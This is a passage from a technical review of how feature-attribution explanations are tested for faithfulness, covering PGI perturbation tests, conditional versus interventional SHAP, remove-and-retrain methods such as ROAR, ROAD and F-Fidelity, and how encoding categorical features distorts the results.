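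Rawal and colleagues apply the objection directly to tests. Under their on-manifold principle, a test's score for an explanation must stay the same if the model's outputs change only for unrealistic inputs. PGI violates this principle whenever its noise produces unrealistic inputs. They add that an explanation of one input shouldn't depend on how the model treats a different one. That goes too far, because their own test, AXE, uses the model's outputs for other real inputs. The principle makes more sense as a requirement that tests use only real inputs.

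Chen and colleagues argue that the choice between interventional and conditional SHAP depends on the purpose. Interventional SHAP was more useful to loan applicants, as described earlier, but they also give a case where the conditional version does better. They took real gene measurements from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. After fitting a Lasso model, they ranked the genes by each version of SHAP and found more of the 40 with the conditional ranking. The biologist wants to know about the disease, so a gene that the model left out in favour of a correlated one is still worth testing. Interventional SHAP did about as well when they replaced Lasso with Elastic Net, and it took seconds, while estimating the conditional values took six hours.

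For a test of faithfulness, the interventional side seems to have the better case in principle, because the test is about the model rather than the disease or the population. But the other side is right that a large gap may come from inputs that nobody will ever submit. It therefore matters what fraction of the inputs are unrealistic, and whether those are only unlikely, like an applicant with a high income and a low credit limit, or impossible, like Hooker and Mentch's example of a pregnant man.

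### Drawing realistic values instead

An obvious fix is to draw the new values conditionally on the features that the test leaves unchanged. The gap is still exactly 0 for features the model ignores, because the test changes the input and queries the model. Janzing and colleagues' objection to conditional SHAP therefore doesn't apply when the test perturbs a single feature.

The trouble is that it can also give almost no gap to features the model relies on. If two standardised features have a correlation of 0.999, knowing one fixes the other to within about 0.045. Take the model

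f = x₁ + 0.1x₃

where x₂ is an unused near-copy of x₁, and x₃ is independent of both. Drawing a new x₁ given the other two changes the output by 0.05 on average. Drawing a new x₃ changes it by 0.11, so x₃ looks more than twice as important as x₁, although its weight is a tenth as large. Without the restriction, a new x₁ would change the output by 1.13.

Averaging over k, as PGI does, creates a further problem. The table shows a conditional version of PGI for two rankings, averaged over many inputs:

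| Ranking | Gap at k = 1 | Gap at k = 2 | Gap at k = 3 | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| x₁, x₃, x₂ (by weight) | 0.05 | 0.12 | 1.13 | 0.44 |
| x₁, x₂, x₃ | 0.05 | 1.13 | 1.13 | 0.77 |

The second ranking scores much better, even though it puts x₂, the unused copy of x₁, ahead of a feature the model uses. As long as x₂ keeps its value, x₁ cannot change. Once both are in the top-k set, they can change together, and the gap increases sharply. The conditional test therefore gives an attribution a higher score for including a feature that has no effect on the model.

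The ten-feature simulation shows a milder form of this. Borgonovo and colleagues calculated how much importance each feature should have under conditional shuffling. With independent features, x₁ and x₂ each get 0.167. At a correlation of 0.9 they each get 0.033, less than the 0.044 for x₇, which has only half their weight. Borgonovo and colleagues call these figures the ground truth because they want to measure the information a feature adds to the others. By the standard of Hooker and Mentch, who treat the weights as the truth, the figures would be wrong.

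Hooker and Mentch recommend conditional shuffling, along with retraining, as an alternative to ordinary shuffling. In a linear model, a feature's conditional importance is proportional to its squared weight times its variance given the other features, so they acknowledge that conditional shuffling lowers the scores of correlated features relative to their weights. Dividing by this variance would correct the scores, but the correction is exact only for linear models.

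The conditional distribution is also unknown for real data, so it has to be estimated with a second model. Aas and colleagues tried several, including a multivariate normal distribution and a method that gives more weight to similar training rows. The normal distribution worked best for normally distributed features, and the similar-rows method worked best for features whose distributions have two peaks. On ten skewed features, the average error in the Shapley values, measured against the conditional target, was 1.18 for ordinary SHAP, 0.38 for the normal distribution and 0.20 for the best combination of methods.

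Borgonovo and colleagues convert each feature to a normal scale, predict it from the others, shuffle only the prediction errors, and convert the result back. This keeps every value within the data's range. They prove that the new rows have the same distribution as the original ones if the dependence between the features is a Gaussian copula. On the ten-feature data, which meet this condition, their estimates nearly matched the calculated values for the linear models and neural networks, but varied more for the random forests.

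Frye and colleagues fill in the missing values with a generative model, a neural network that learns to produce realistic data. Recent work on images gives some reason to doubt that more realistic inputs always help. In *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?*, Kavak and Wachinger (2026) studied versions of Integrated Gradients that move from a baseline to the image along a path produced by a generative model. On three image datasets and with two kinds of classifier, a straight line from a baseline of random noise did as well as or better than these generated paths on deletion and insertion. This evidence concerns how to compute attributions rather than how to score them. Deletion also uses unrealistic images, so it may favour methods that do the same.

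Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, propose a version of SHAP that queries the model only on the data manifold. They accept that a model's behaviour away from the data may be irrelevant, but find that conditional methods depend too much on how the inputs are distributed and can mislead. A perturbation test could similarly add independent noise and discard unrealistic inputs. However, few draws would remain if two features were nearly identical and the noise was wide. At a correlation of 0.999 and σ = 1, only about 7 per cent of draws would leave the two features within two standard deviations of their usual difference.

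### Perturbing correlated features as a group

Another option is to treat strongly correlated features as one unit and perturb them together, which keeps their relation intact. In the last model, drawing a new pair (x₁, x₂) from the data changes the output by 1.13 on average, compared with 0.11 for x₃, so the pair correctly ranks first. However, the test no longer shows which feature in the pair the model uses. That would matter little to an applicant if both features were near-copies of the same income figure.

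Features' separate scores don't determine their effect as a group. In the model with weights of 5, −5 and 2, each correlated feature looks more important than the third when perturbed alone, but replacing both with a newly drawn pair changes the output by 1.8 on average, compared with 2.3 for the third feature. Hooker and Mentch make the same point about permutation importance. The most reliable check they know of is to remove or shuffle pairs of features together and then retrain the model.

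The tester has to decide which features belong together. Aas and colleagues do this with Kendall's τ, which measures how consistently two features rise and fall together, even if the relation isn't linear. They define the distance between two features as 1 − |τ|, so that strong negative relations count too, and merge the closest features step by step. They then add up the Shapley values within each group.

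They applied this to a model that predicts mortgage default from 28 summaries of customers' bank accounts, such as the highest balance over a year, and obtained twelve groups. For one customer, the same group raised the predicted risk most according to their conditional version of SHAP and lowered it most according to the ordinary version. Grouping features therefore doesn't settle which version to use. A perturbation test could use the same groups, with attribution scores for groups instead of single features.

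OpenXAI's synthetic dataset can't show how much correlation between features affects PGI in practice, because Agarwal and colleagues deliberately made its features independent within each cluster. Adding independent noise to these features is therefore harmless as long as the perturbed point stays within its cluster. Features in their real datasets aren't guaranteed to be independent, but the published PGI scores for those datasets were still computed by adding independent noise to each feature.

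## Experiments that retrain or adapt the model

Suppose a test blacks out half of a photograph and the classifier's confidence falls from 0.9 to 0.2. The classifier may have lost information it needed, or it may respond erratically to any half-black photograph because it was never trained on one. The size of the fall doesn't show which. Researchers disagree about whether it is legitimate to test a model on unrealistic inputs, as the previous section described. The studies below treat such inputs as a problem, and most change the model so that the altered inputs are no longer unusual for it.

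### Removing features and training again

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed the best-known remedy, which they call ROAR, for "remove and retrain". (This is Sara Hooker. Giles Hooker co-wrote the shuffling simulations in the previous section.) It works on a whole dataset of images:

1. Train a classifier and compute an attribution for every training and test image.
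2. In each image, replace the t per cent of pixels with the highest scores by the average colour.
3. Train a new classifier from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images. A lower accuracy means a better attribution.
5. Repeat the training five times for each t from 10 to 90, and average.
6. Do the same for a random ranking of the pixels and for an edge detector, neither of which uses the classifier.

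On ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs, the original classifier was 76.7 per cent accurate. Its accuracy fell to 0.5 per cent when 90 per cent of the pixels were removed at random, but a classifier retrained on images altered in this way reached 63.5 per cent. Most of the fall was therefore due to the unfamiliar input rather than the loss of information.

They also ran the reverse test, which keeps the top-ranked pixels and removes the rest. The table gives the retrained models' accuracy on ImageNet in per cent. SmoothGrad-Squared averages the squared gradients over noisy copies of the image, and VarGrad takes the variance of the unsquared gradients.

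| Ranking | Top 90% removed (lower is better) | Only top 10% kept (higher is better) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 63.5 | 63.6 |
| Edge detector | 65.9 | 65.8 |
| Gradient | 66.8 | 67.6 |
| Integrated Gradients | 68.2 | 70.4 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 11.1 | 63.3 |
| VarGrad | 10.4 | 53.4 |

The paper is famous for the first column, in which the gradient and Integrated Gradients do worse than chance while the last two methods do far better. The second column shows the reverse. Hooker and colleagues preferred removing pixels because keeping pixels distinguished the methods less clearly, but that is a weak reason to ignore the opposite result.

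*Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, 2026) repeated the removal test on three smaller image datasets. The gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients again did worse than random. The researchers blame the signs of the attributions. Removing the pixels with the highest attributions first leaves those with the most negative ones in the image, and these often carry a lot of information about the class. A feature can raise the network's raw score for the right class and still get a negative attribution, because it raises the scores of other classes more.

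The table fits this explanation. For the gradient, the lowest-scoring tenth of the pixels supports almost the same accuracy as the highest-scoring tenth (66.8 and 67.6 per cent), and both beat a random tenth. Hooker and colleagues found that squaring the scores before ranking, which gives the same order as ranking by absolute size, made all three of their basic methods slightly better than random. The claim that popular attributions are no better than chance thus depends on ranking by signed scores. PGI avoids this particular problem because it ranks by absolute size.

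Cai and colleagues propose keeping the top-ranked pixels and retraining only the network's last layer. With a tenth of the data and a tenth of the training epochs, this takes about a hundredth of the time. Integrated Gradients came first on all three small datasets. They take this as a sign that the test works, because they think Integrated Gradients has the strongest theory behind it. That reasoning is partly circular, and the test also filled in removed pixels with the same baseline that Integrated Gradients uses, which may have helped it. On ImageNet with a transformer network, Integrated Gradients did about as well as a random ranking, though a version averaged over noisy inputs did well.

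### A new model can use what the old one ignored

A more basic objection to retraining is that it tests a different model. Take the bank model from the previous section, which doubles the income stated on the form and ignores the nearly identical figure from the tax return. A correct attribution ranks the stated income first. If the tester removes that column and retrains, the new model learns to use the tax return figure instead, and its accuracy hardly changes. An attribution that wrongly ranks the tax return figure first gets the same result. PGI distinguishes the two attributions because noise on the stated income changes the original model's output, while noise on the tax return figure never does.

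Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not fall until every copy of a piece of information has been removed. They suggest looking for a sudden drop in accuracy as t increases. For models that ignore some features completely, they recommend deleting those features before retraining. That would fix the bank example, but it wouldn't help if the model gave the tax return a tiny weight instead of none. Another option is to recompute the attribution after each round of removal and retraining. In the bank example, the second attribution would identify the tax return, and removing it would lower the accuracy. But the test would then be scoring attributions for two different models.

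In *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain*, Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2022) left ROAR out of their benchmark because they wanted to evaluate attributions that describe a particular model. They argue that ROAR instead measures how informative features are in the data.

To validate ROAR, Hooker and colleagues generated data with 16 features, only four of which carried a signal about the label, and fitted a linear model. They then removed features in the worst possible order, starting with the 12 uninformative ones. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, which made this bad ranking look good, but with retraining it held up until all 12 were gone. They concluded that the test requires retraining the model.

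But their formula also adds one shared random number to all 16 features, in different amounts. A linear model can use the 12 uninformative features to estimate this shared noise and subtract it from the other four. The best weights are proportional to

aⱼ − dⱼ × (a·d) / (d·d + 0.01)

where aⱼ is the amount of signal in feature j, dⱼ is the amount of shared noise, and a·d and d·d are sums of products over all the features. For the 12 uninformative features aⱼ is 0, but the weight generally isn't. The fitted model really did depend on them, so the rapid fall in accuracy was correct as a description of that model. Retraining showed that another model could manage without them.

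### When the shape of the gap gives the answer away

Retraining also creates a new source of error. Imagine a task in which the classifier must decide whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture. A faithful attribution marks the object, and the tester paints over it. The retrained classifier can learn that a blank patch on the left means "left", so its accuracy stays high and the faithful attribution gets a bad score. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, call this class information leakage. They split the information about the class C in an altered image x′ into three parts, where M is the mask, the pattern of removed pixels:

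I(x′; C) = I(x′; C | M) + I(M; C) − I(M; C | x′)

The first term on the right is the information in the picture once the mask is known, which is what the test should measure. The second is the information in the mask. The third is the information the mask adds once the altered picture is known. If all the removed pixels have the same fixed colour, anyone can work out the mask from the altered picture, so the third term is 0 and the information in the mask counts in full.

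The leak can be very large. CIFAR-10 is a set of small photographs in ten classes. A network trained on the masks alone, without any pixel values, reached almost 80 per cent accuracy on it, compared with 85 per cent for a network that received the full images.

Their replacement for ROAR, called ROAD ("remove and debias"), makes the mask hard to detect:

1. Set each removed pixel equal to a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with a weight of 1/6 for the four direct neighbours and 1/12 for the four diagonal ones.
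2. Solve these equations together, because some of the neighbours may be missing too.
3. Add a little noise, with σ = 0.1, so that a network can't recognise the averages.
4. Run the original classifier on the result, without retraining.

They judged the new filling method by how closely different versions of the test agreed when ranking eight attribution methods. When removed pixels were filled with a fixed colour and the model was retrained, removing the most relevant pixels first and removing the least relevant first gave unrelated rankings (rank correlation −0.01). The new filling method raised this correlation to 0.61. It also meant that retraining made little difference to the rankings. The correlation between rankings with and without retraining rose from 0.15 to 0.84 for one order of removal and from 0.09 to 0.94 for the other. Skipping retraining cut the time needed to score one attribution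 method from 65 minutes to 33 seconds.

Agreement between tests is reassuring only if the tests don't share a bias. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023, revised 2026) found a bias shared by ROAR and ROAD. They blurred attribution maps before testing them. Blurring uses neither the image nor the model, so it can't add information about how the model works. Yet a Gaussian blur improved the score in 76 of 81 comparisons under ROAR and 78 of 81 under ROAD.

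Both tests seem to favour compact regions. On photographs of 200 bird species, removing 90 per cent of the pixels as one random rectangle lowered the retrained model's accuracy to 5 per cent, while removing the same number of scattered pixels left it at 62 per cent. This may partly explain why SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did so well under ROAR. Hooker and colleagues noticed that these two methods tended to remove whole objects, whereas the others removed pixels scattered over the image.

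Song and colleagues also give a counterexample with two features, both fair coin flips, where the correct label equals the first. An attribution ranks feature 1 highest in half of the cases and feature 2 highest in the other half, depending on which one the model relies on. Removing the highest-ranked feature leaves the label recoverable half the time. A rule that ignores the attribution and always removes feature 1 makes the label unrecoverable every time, so it gets a better ROAR score even though it contains no information about the model. Unlike the bias towards compact regions, which needs neighbouring pixels, this problem could arise just as easily in tabular data.

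### Training the model on masked inputs

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, disagree with how ROAR frames the problem. They argue that a single trained model's output certainly fell because the tester replaced some features and that model responded. Asking what would have happened if the altered input had been familiar means asking about a different model.

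Their own objection is that the model's response may depend on accidents of training. Suppose someone trains a language model to label single words as positive or negative, then tests an explanation by replacing the word with a special mask symbol. That symbol never appeared in this training, so the model's output depends largely on its starting weights and settings rather than on what it learned about the task. People don't expect an explanation's score to reflect those weights and settings.

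They therefore add a masked copy of every text to each training batch, with the same label and only 5 to 50 per cent of the words left. Over six text datasets, this lowered accuracy on ordinary inputs by an average of 0.7 percentage points and raised it on masked inputs by up to 22.9 points. The added copies also nearly eliminated the differences between ways of removing words, which were considerable for ordinary models. In those models, filling the gaps with plausible words from a language model, the most realistic option, regularly lowered accuracy by over 10 points more than masking did.

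The new training changed the scores of explanations a lot, and it also changed how methods ranked. On BoolQ, a dataset of yes/no questions, the comprehensiveness of the best explanation found by random search dropped from 55.8 to 31.6 points. On a dataset of sentence pairs, LIME had a worse sufficiency score before the new training than Anchors, a method that searches for a set of words that almost always preserves the prediction. After the new training, LIME had the better score.

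Hase and colleagues interpret the lower scores as evidence that unfamiliar inputs had inflated the old ones. But besides making the model familiar with masks, the new training may have changed which words it uses, and the comparison can't separate the two effects. This doesn't matter if the newly trained model is the one deployed, because the test then applies to the model in use. However, the new scores can't be used to determine which explanations were right for a model that was already deployed.

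Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, developed the idea into a full procedure. During fine-tuning, they masked between 0 and 100 per cent of the words in half of each batch, leaving the other half unmasked. They then masked the top-ranked words in steps, recomputing the attribution each time so that a second copy of the same information couldn't hide the importance of the first. At every step, a statistical check compared the network's internal activations with those for randomly masked validation texts. They counted an attribution as faithful only if masking its top-ranked words reduced the model's performance more than masking random words did. On 16 datasets, the training didn't reduce performance on ordinary text.

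Madsen and colleagues point out that the statistical check can detect unfamiliar inputs but can't prove that an input is familiar. They also found that attribution methods that mask words scored better than gradients, which is unsurprising because the test masks words too. The same kind of match between method and test favours the gradient under PGI.

In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, the latest version of the proposal, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) trained an eight-billion-parameter language model from the beginning to fill in masked words, so that masked text is an ordinary input. They define an attribution as faithful if it predicts the effect of an intervention to within a set tolerance and the intervention is of a kind the model was trained on. Perturbing an ordinary model with arbitrary replacement values fails the second condition, because the result shows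 how the model extrapolates.

Their model came within about 10 per cent of the average benchmark score of similar open models that had 2 to 16 times as much training compute. It also has other built-in constraints, so this comparison doesn't show how much masking alone affects performance. Familiarity with masks doesn't solve every problem either. In the earlier example of the two solvent guarantors, masking either one would still change nothing.

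### Fine-tuning a copy and removing less

Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024), in *F-Fidelity*, combine a light form of retraining with a limit on how much the test removes:

1. Copy the model and fine-tune the copy on inputs with random parts missing, up to a fraction β of the whole.
2. Take the s top-ranked features of a test input and remove a random selection of them, never more than β of the whole input.
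3. Measure how much the copy's accuracy falls, averaged over many selections and inputs.

The masks in the first step don't depend on any attribution, so they can't leak the class the way ROAR's masks do. The same copy of the model can also be used to test every attribution method.

To check the test, they made six versions of an established attribution, the first with no added noise and each later one with more random noise than the last. A good test should give each version a worse score than the one before. In the table, −1 means the test ranked the six versions in exactly the right order, and +1 means it ranked them in exactly the reverse order. GradCAM is a method that marks broad regions of an image. CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet are collections of small photographs.

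| Test | CIFAR-100, GradCAM | CIFAR-100, SmoothGrad-Squared | Tiny ImageNet, GradCAM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Removal, original model | 0.81 | −0.68 | −0.97 |
| ROAR | 0.99 | −0.66 | 0.63 |
| Partial random removal, original model | 0.20 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| F-Fidelity | −0.60 | −1.00 | −1.00 |

ROAR did badly here, and for GradCAM on CIFAR-100 it ranked the noisier version higher almost every time. The method in the third row removes only a random part of the top-ranked pixels, without changing the model, yet it matches F-Fidelity in two of the three columns. Much of the improvement seems to come from removing fewer pixels, and fine-tuning seems to make a difference only in the hardest case.

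The problem also varies with the data and with whether the test removes or keeps the top-ranked features. When the tests kept the top-ranked pixels, all four got the order right on both image datasets. For sentences from film reviews, even plain removal with the original model made no mistakes. For readings from 20 boiler sensors, all the tests worked well when they removed the top-ranked readings. But when they kept those readings and removed the rest, plain removal scored 0.22, ROAR 0.36 and F-Fidelity 0.86, where 1 is perfect.

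This design is useful because the correct order is known, but it only shows that a test can detect random noise in an attribution. Choosing between SHAP and the gradient is a different task, because both can be exact and still disagree. The fine-tuned copy is also a new model, although it is probably closer to the original than a model trained from scratch.

### What carries over to small noise on tables

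These studies demonstrated their remedies by removing parts of images, texts and sensor recordings. PGI makes smaller changes to the columns of a table, so some of the remedies are unnecessary for PGI and others would need to be adapted.

ROAR-style retraining wouldn't work with small noise. Adding noise of σ = 0.1 to a standardised feature in every row leaves the noisy column with a correlation of 0.995 with the original. A retrained model would therefore perform almost as well, whichever feature the attribution had ranked highest. Removing columns would have a measurable effect, and tabular models are often quick to train, but the test would then measure the information in the data.

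In tables, the mask can leak information if the tester replaces values with a constant. Suppose an attribution ranks missed payments first only for applicants who have missed some. If the tester replaces those values with the column's mean, a retrained decision tree can learn that a value exactly equal to the mean indicates an applicant who has missed payments. Gaussian noise leaves no such marker. ROAD fills gaps using neighbouring pixels, so its method has no direct equivalent in tables. The closest substitute is to predict the value from the other columns, which has the drawbacks of conditional perturbation described earlier.

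The limit on how much the test removes is easy to adopt. With 23 features and β = 0.25, the test would perturb at most five features at once. OpenXAI's published scores already come close to this limit, since they seem to use only the top quarter of the features.

Hameed and colleagues, who work with tabular data, avoid retraining because they see no consensus on how to interpret explanations from a retrained substitute. Instead, they use simple controls, such as adding four columns of random numbers to the data before training the model. Any feature that ranks below the best of these columns is probably unimportant, and testers should not give much weight to the effect of changing it. This control would work equally well with PGI.

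Training on perturbed inputs transfers most directly, since a bank could add Gaussian noise to its training data, but it can change how much the model depends on each feature, which is what PGI measures. In the example with two income figures, if the outcome is exactly twice the stated income, an ordinary linear regression gives the stated income a weight of 2 and the other figure a weight of 0. If the bank adds independent noise of σ = 0.1 to both columns in every training row, the best weights become about 1.09 and 0.90, because averaging two noisy copies of the same figure reduces the error.

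The two models make practically the same predictions for real applicants, but at σ = 0.1 the prediction gap for the stated income falls from 0.16 in the old model to 0.09 in the new one, and the gap for the tax return rises from 0 to 0.07. The new gaps are the right ones to use if the bank deploys the new model. But if it keeps the old model and uses the new one only for testing, an attribution that correctly gives the tax return no importance will appear to have missed an important feature.

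## Categorical features: how encoding changes the result

Gaussian noise can be added directly to a numeric feature such as income, but not to a category such as occupation. Most models need numbers, so people first encode each category as one or more numbers, and the effect of the noise depends on that encoding.

### Noise on integer codes

The simplest encoding gives each category an integer, such as 1 for renting, 2 for owning and 3 for living with family. The order is arbitrary, but it puts renting closer to owning than to living with family.

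Integer codes also make the strength of the perturbation depend on the number of categories. After min-max scaling, three codes lie 0.5 apart, and noise with σ = 0.1 moves an applicant in the first category past the midpoint between the first two codes in 0.6 per cent of draws. Eleven codes lie 0.1 apart, and the same noise moves the applicant past that midpoint in 31 per cent of draws. If a decision tree splits at the midpoints, its output will change about 50 times as often for the feature with more categories.

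Hashemi and Fathi (2020), in *PermuteAttack*, met this problem when looking for small changes to a credit application that would alter a model's decision. They rejected added noise because it gives categorical features unlikely values, and instead took replacement values from the same column of the training data. If a feature was one-hot encoded, they converted its columns to a single code, replaced it and converted the result back. *Module ablation.distributions*, part of the bank Capital One's open-source code for testing attributions, raises an error if a user tries to add Gaussian noise to categorical features.

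### Flips and noise are hard to balance

OpenXAI flips discrete features instead. Agarwal and colleagues chose a flip probability, about 0.08 at σ = 0.1, that gives flips and noise the same average absolute change. But noise changes a feature slightly in every draw, while a flip is rare and changes it from 0 to 1, so the mean squared change is 0.08 for flips and 0.01 for noise.

In a linear model, this affects the result for a set of features but not for a single feature. Noise on several continuous features partly cancels out, so the prediction gap for n equally weighted features grows in proportion to √n. Flips of 0/1 features rarely happen together, so they rarely cancel out, and the gap grows almost in proportion to n. For four continuous features with a weight of 1, the gap is 0.16. For four 0/1 features with the same weight, it is 0.32 if every flip pushes the output in the same direction,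 and 0.27 if two push it up and two push it down.

As a result, ranking features by weight may no longer give the best PGI. Suppose a linear model has two continuous features, a and b, each with a weight of 1, and two 0/1 features, c and d, each with a weight of 0.8. Flipping either c or d from 0 to 1 raises the output by 0.8.

| Ranking | Gap at k = 1 | Gap at k = 2 | Gap at k = 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
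| By weight: a, b, c, d | 0.080 | 0.113 | 0.168 |
| a, c, d, b | 0.080 | 0.137 | 0.195 |

The second ranking scores better even though it puts b last, behind two features with smaller weights. This may partly explain why LIME got a slightly higher PGI than the gradient on Adult Income, even though LIME matched the coefficients less well.

In models with thresholds, even single features are hard to compare, because flipping a binary feature crosses every threshold between 0 and 1, while adding small noise to a continuous feature may not cross any threshold.

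Barr and colleagues say it is difficult to fairly balance flips of categorical features with noise added to continuous ones. They use a flip probability of 0.3 with a noise scale of 0.1, which makes flips much stronger than in OpenXAI. The table compares a 0/1 feature with a continuous feature of the same weight.

| Settings | Noise scale | Flip probability | Average change from flips, relative to noise | Average squared change from flips, relative to noise |
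| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenXAI library defaults | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.75 | 12 |
| OpenXAI paper | 0.1 | 0.08 | 1 | 8 |
| Barr and colleagues | 0.1 | 0.3 | 3.8 | 30 |

Suppose a linear model has a continuous feature with a weight of 1 and a 0/1 feature with a weight of 0.3. With the OpenXAI paper's settings, the gaps are 0.080 and 0.024, so the continuous feature ranks first. With Barr and colleagues' settings, they are 0.080 and 0.090, so the 0/1 feature ranks first. Neither choice of settings is clearly right, because a change in income and a change from renting to owning have no common unit.

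### Flipping one-hot columns

One-hot encoding creates a further problem, because exactly one of the columns for each categorical feature must be 1. Flipping a single column always breaks this rule, leaving the applicant with either no category or two.

Suppose a feature has five categories and the test flips each of its columns independently with a probability of 0.08. In 66 per cent of draws, no column flips. A valid change requires the current category's column to switch off, exactly one other column to switch on, and the rest to stay the same:

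4 × 0.08² × 0.92³ ≈ 0.02

The other 32 per cent of draws are impossible inputs, so about 94 per cent of the draws that change anything produce one.

The problem gets worse as the test perturbs more features. German Credit has 13 categorical features with about four columns each. If the test flips all of these columns independently, fewer than 2 per cent of draws give every feature exactly one category. PGU perturbs everything outside the top-k set, so when k is small it perturbs nearly all of these columns. Agarwal and colleagues set the flip probability in an appendix but give no rule there for one-hot groups, so these figures apply to OpenXAI only if its code flips each column independently.

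Impossible inputs can also make PGI depend on differences between models that never affect an applicant. Consider two linear models:

Model A: 0.40 + 0.4 × income + 0 × rents + 0.3 × owns + 0.1 × lives with family

Model B: −0.10 + 0.4 × income + 0.5 × rents + 0.8 × owns + 0.6 × lives with family

Model B adds 0.5 to each housing weight and subtracts 0.5 from the constant. Every applicant has exactly one kind of housing, so the two models always give the same output. The prediction gaps for single columns are nevertheless very different:

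| Perturbed column | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Income (noise) | 0.032 | 0.032 |
| Rents (flip) | 0 | 0.040 |
| Owns (flip) | 0.024 | 0.064 |
| Lives with family (flip) | 0.008 | 0.048 |

An attribution gets the best PGI only if it ranks income first for model A and last for model B. Adding Gaussian noise to the columns causes the same problem. Replacing one valid category with another avoids this problem, because both models' predictions then change by the same amount.

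Testing a model on unrealistic inputs is harder to justify for categorical features than for correlated numeric ones. An applicant can misstate their income, but they can't submit two kinds of housing if the form allows only one.

### Treating each category as one feature

Hameed and colleagues propose two changes for categorical features. They add up the attribution scores of all the columns in a one-hot group, so that each feature has one score and one rank. They then perturb the feature by replacing its category with another valid one. They tried three kinds of replacement:

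| Replacement | Numerical feature | Categorical feature |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Median | The median | The most common category |
| Marginal | A value drawn from the training data | A category drawn from the training data |
| Maximum distance | The minimum or maximum, whichever is further away | Any other category, all equally likely |

They ran 1,350 experiments on five datasets, using neural networks and three attribution methods: Integrated Gradients and two versions of SHAP. Of the datasets, only German Credit, Adult Income and an artificial one have categorical features.

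In the paper's example, the ablation curve is smoother, and more of it is usable, when each categorical feature is treated as one feature by adding up the scores of its one-hot columns. The paper disregards everything after the highest-ranked random control column. In its version of Adult Income, eight categorical features become 100 one-hot columns, most of which have little importance. A random column can easily outrank many of these, which shortens the usable part of the curve. Adding up the scores removes most of the unimportant columns from the ranking, so the usable part is longer.

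Barr and colleagues found much the same. When they left the columns separate, the model's performance sometimes rose as they replaced more of them, though with a consistent ranking it should only fall. After they combined the columns, large rises occurred only after they had passed the best-ranked random column.

This evidence is suggestive but limited. Hameed and colleagues don't report how much the curves improved overall. They also changed both the ranking and the perturbation in their example, so we can't tell which change helped. Avoiding impossible inputs alone could make the curve smoother, even if the new ranking were no more faithful than the old one.

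Hameed and colleagues' results for the maximum-distance replacement give some further support for using valid categories. They measured the area by which each ablation curve fell below the performance of a model trained on shuffled labels. Falling below that level suggests that the inputs have become too unusual. For rankings computed separately for each row, this area averaged 0.024 with the maximum-distance replacement, 0.007 with the median and 0.008 with the marginal replacement. On Adult Income, however, some curves stayed above that level even with the maximum-distance replacement. The researchers think this is probably because so many of the dataset's features are categorical, so they received ordinary categories instead of extreme values.

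The attribution method can still use impossible inputs even when the test uses only valid categories. In Capital One's code, the baselines for SHAP and Integrated Gradients stay in one-hot form. The median of a one-hot column is 0 unless at least half of the rows have that category. If no category is that common, the median baseline represents an applicant with no category.

### Cancellation, rare categories and impossible combinations

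Capital One's *Module ablation.explanations* adds up the signed scores in each group, so positive and negative scores can cancel. Suppose a linear model gives renting a weight of −0.2, owning 0.2 and living with family 0, and that 40 per cent of applicants rent, 40 per cent own and 20 per cent live with family. For an applicant who lives with family, SHAP gives the three columns scores of +0.08, −0.08 and 0, which add up to 0, so housing ranks last.

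Ranking housing last is correct as a measure of contribution, because living with family puts the applicant exactly at the average for housing. But changing to either renting or owning would move the output by 0.2, so a perturbation test would penalise the attribution for this ranking. The same conflict between contribution and sensitivity occurs with numerical features.

Adding up the scores makes sense for SHAP because the total for a linear model is the category's effect relative to the average. Models A and B above make identical decisions, and their SHAP totals for housing are the same. Their housing gradients, however, add up to 0.4 in model A and 1.9 in model B. Adding up absolute scores would prevent cancellation, but it would favour features with many categories, since forty columns with meaningless scores of 0.01 would add up to 0.4.

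Rare categories cause difficulties when choosing the replacement. Suppose 95 per cent of applicants are in one category and 5 per cent in another, and that switching between them changes the output by 0.4. The prediction gap depends heavily on how the test picks the new category:

| Replacement | Applicant in the common category | Applicant in the rare category |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The most common category | 0 | 0.40 |
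| A category drawn by its frequency | 0.02 | 0.38 |
| Any other category, all equally likely | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Using the most common category makes the feature look irrelevant for 95 per cent of applicants. Picking one of the other categories with equal probability avoids this, but if there are several, it picks rare ones as often as common ones. In a dataset of 1,000 applicants, a category that covers 1 per cent of them has only ten members, so the model's output for it may be unreliable.

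Valid categories can also form impossible combinations. Adult Income records marital status and family relationship as separate features. Capital One's marginal replacement draws each feature independently, so it could list someone who has never married as a husband. A tester could instead draw the category conditionally on the other features. mlr-org's *Package 'xplainfi'*, a software library for measuring feature importance, includes a conditional sampler based on random forests that handles numerical and categorical data. However, as with numerical features, conditional draws understate the importance of features that others almost determine. The tester could also replace the two features together, but this would score them only as a pair.

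Researchers can avoid all these problems by using only numerical features, but then their results don't apply to categorical ones. The artificial data in OpenXAI and in Barr and colleagues' shuffling experiment are purely numerical, whereas Hameed and colleagues' data include five categorical features. Researchers can also drop the categorical columns from a real dataset before training, but then they are testing explanations of a different model.

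### Words as categories

A word is also a category, chosen from a vocabulary of many thousands, and no small change turns one word into another. Kroeger, Ley and colleagues (2023) therefore used two versions of PGI in *In-Context Explainers*, where they tested language models' explanations of other models' predictions. For tables, they used Gaussian noise. For Amazon, IMDb and Yelp reviews, they masked the top-ranked words and averaged the results over k = 1 to 3.

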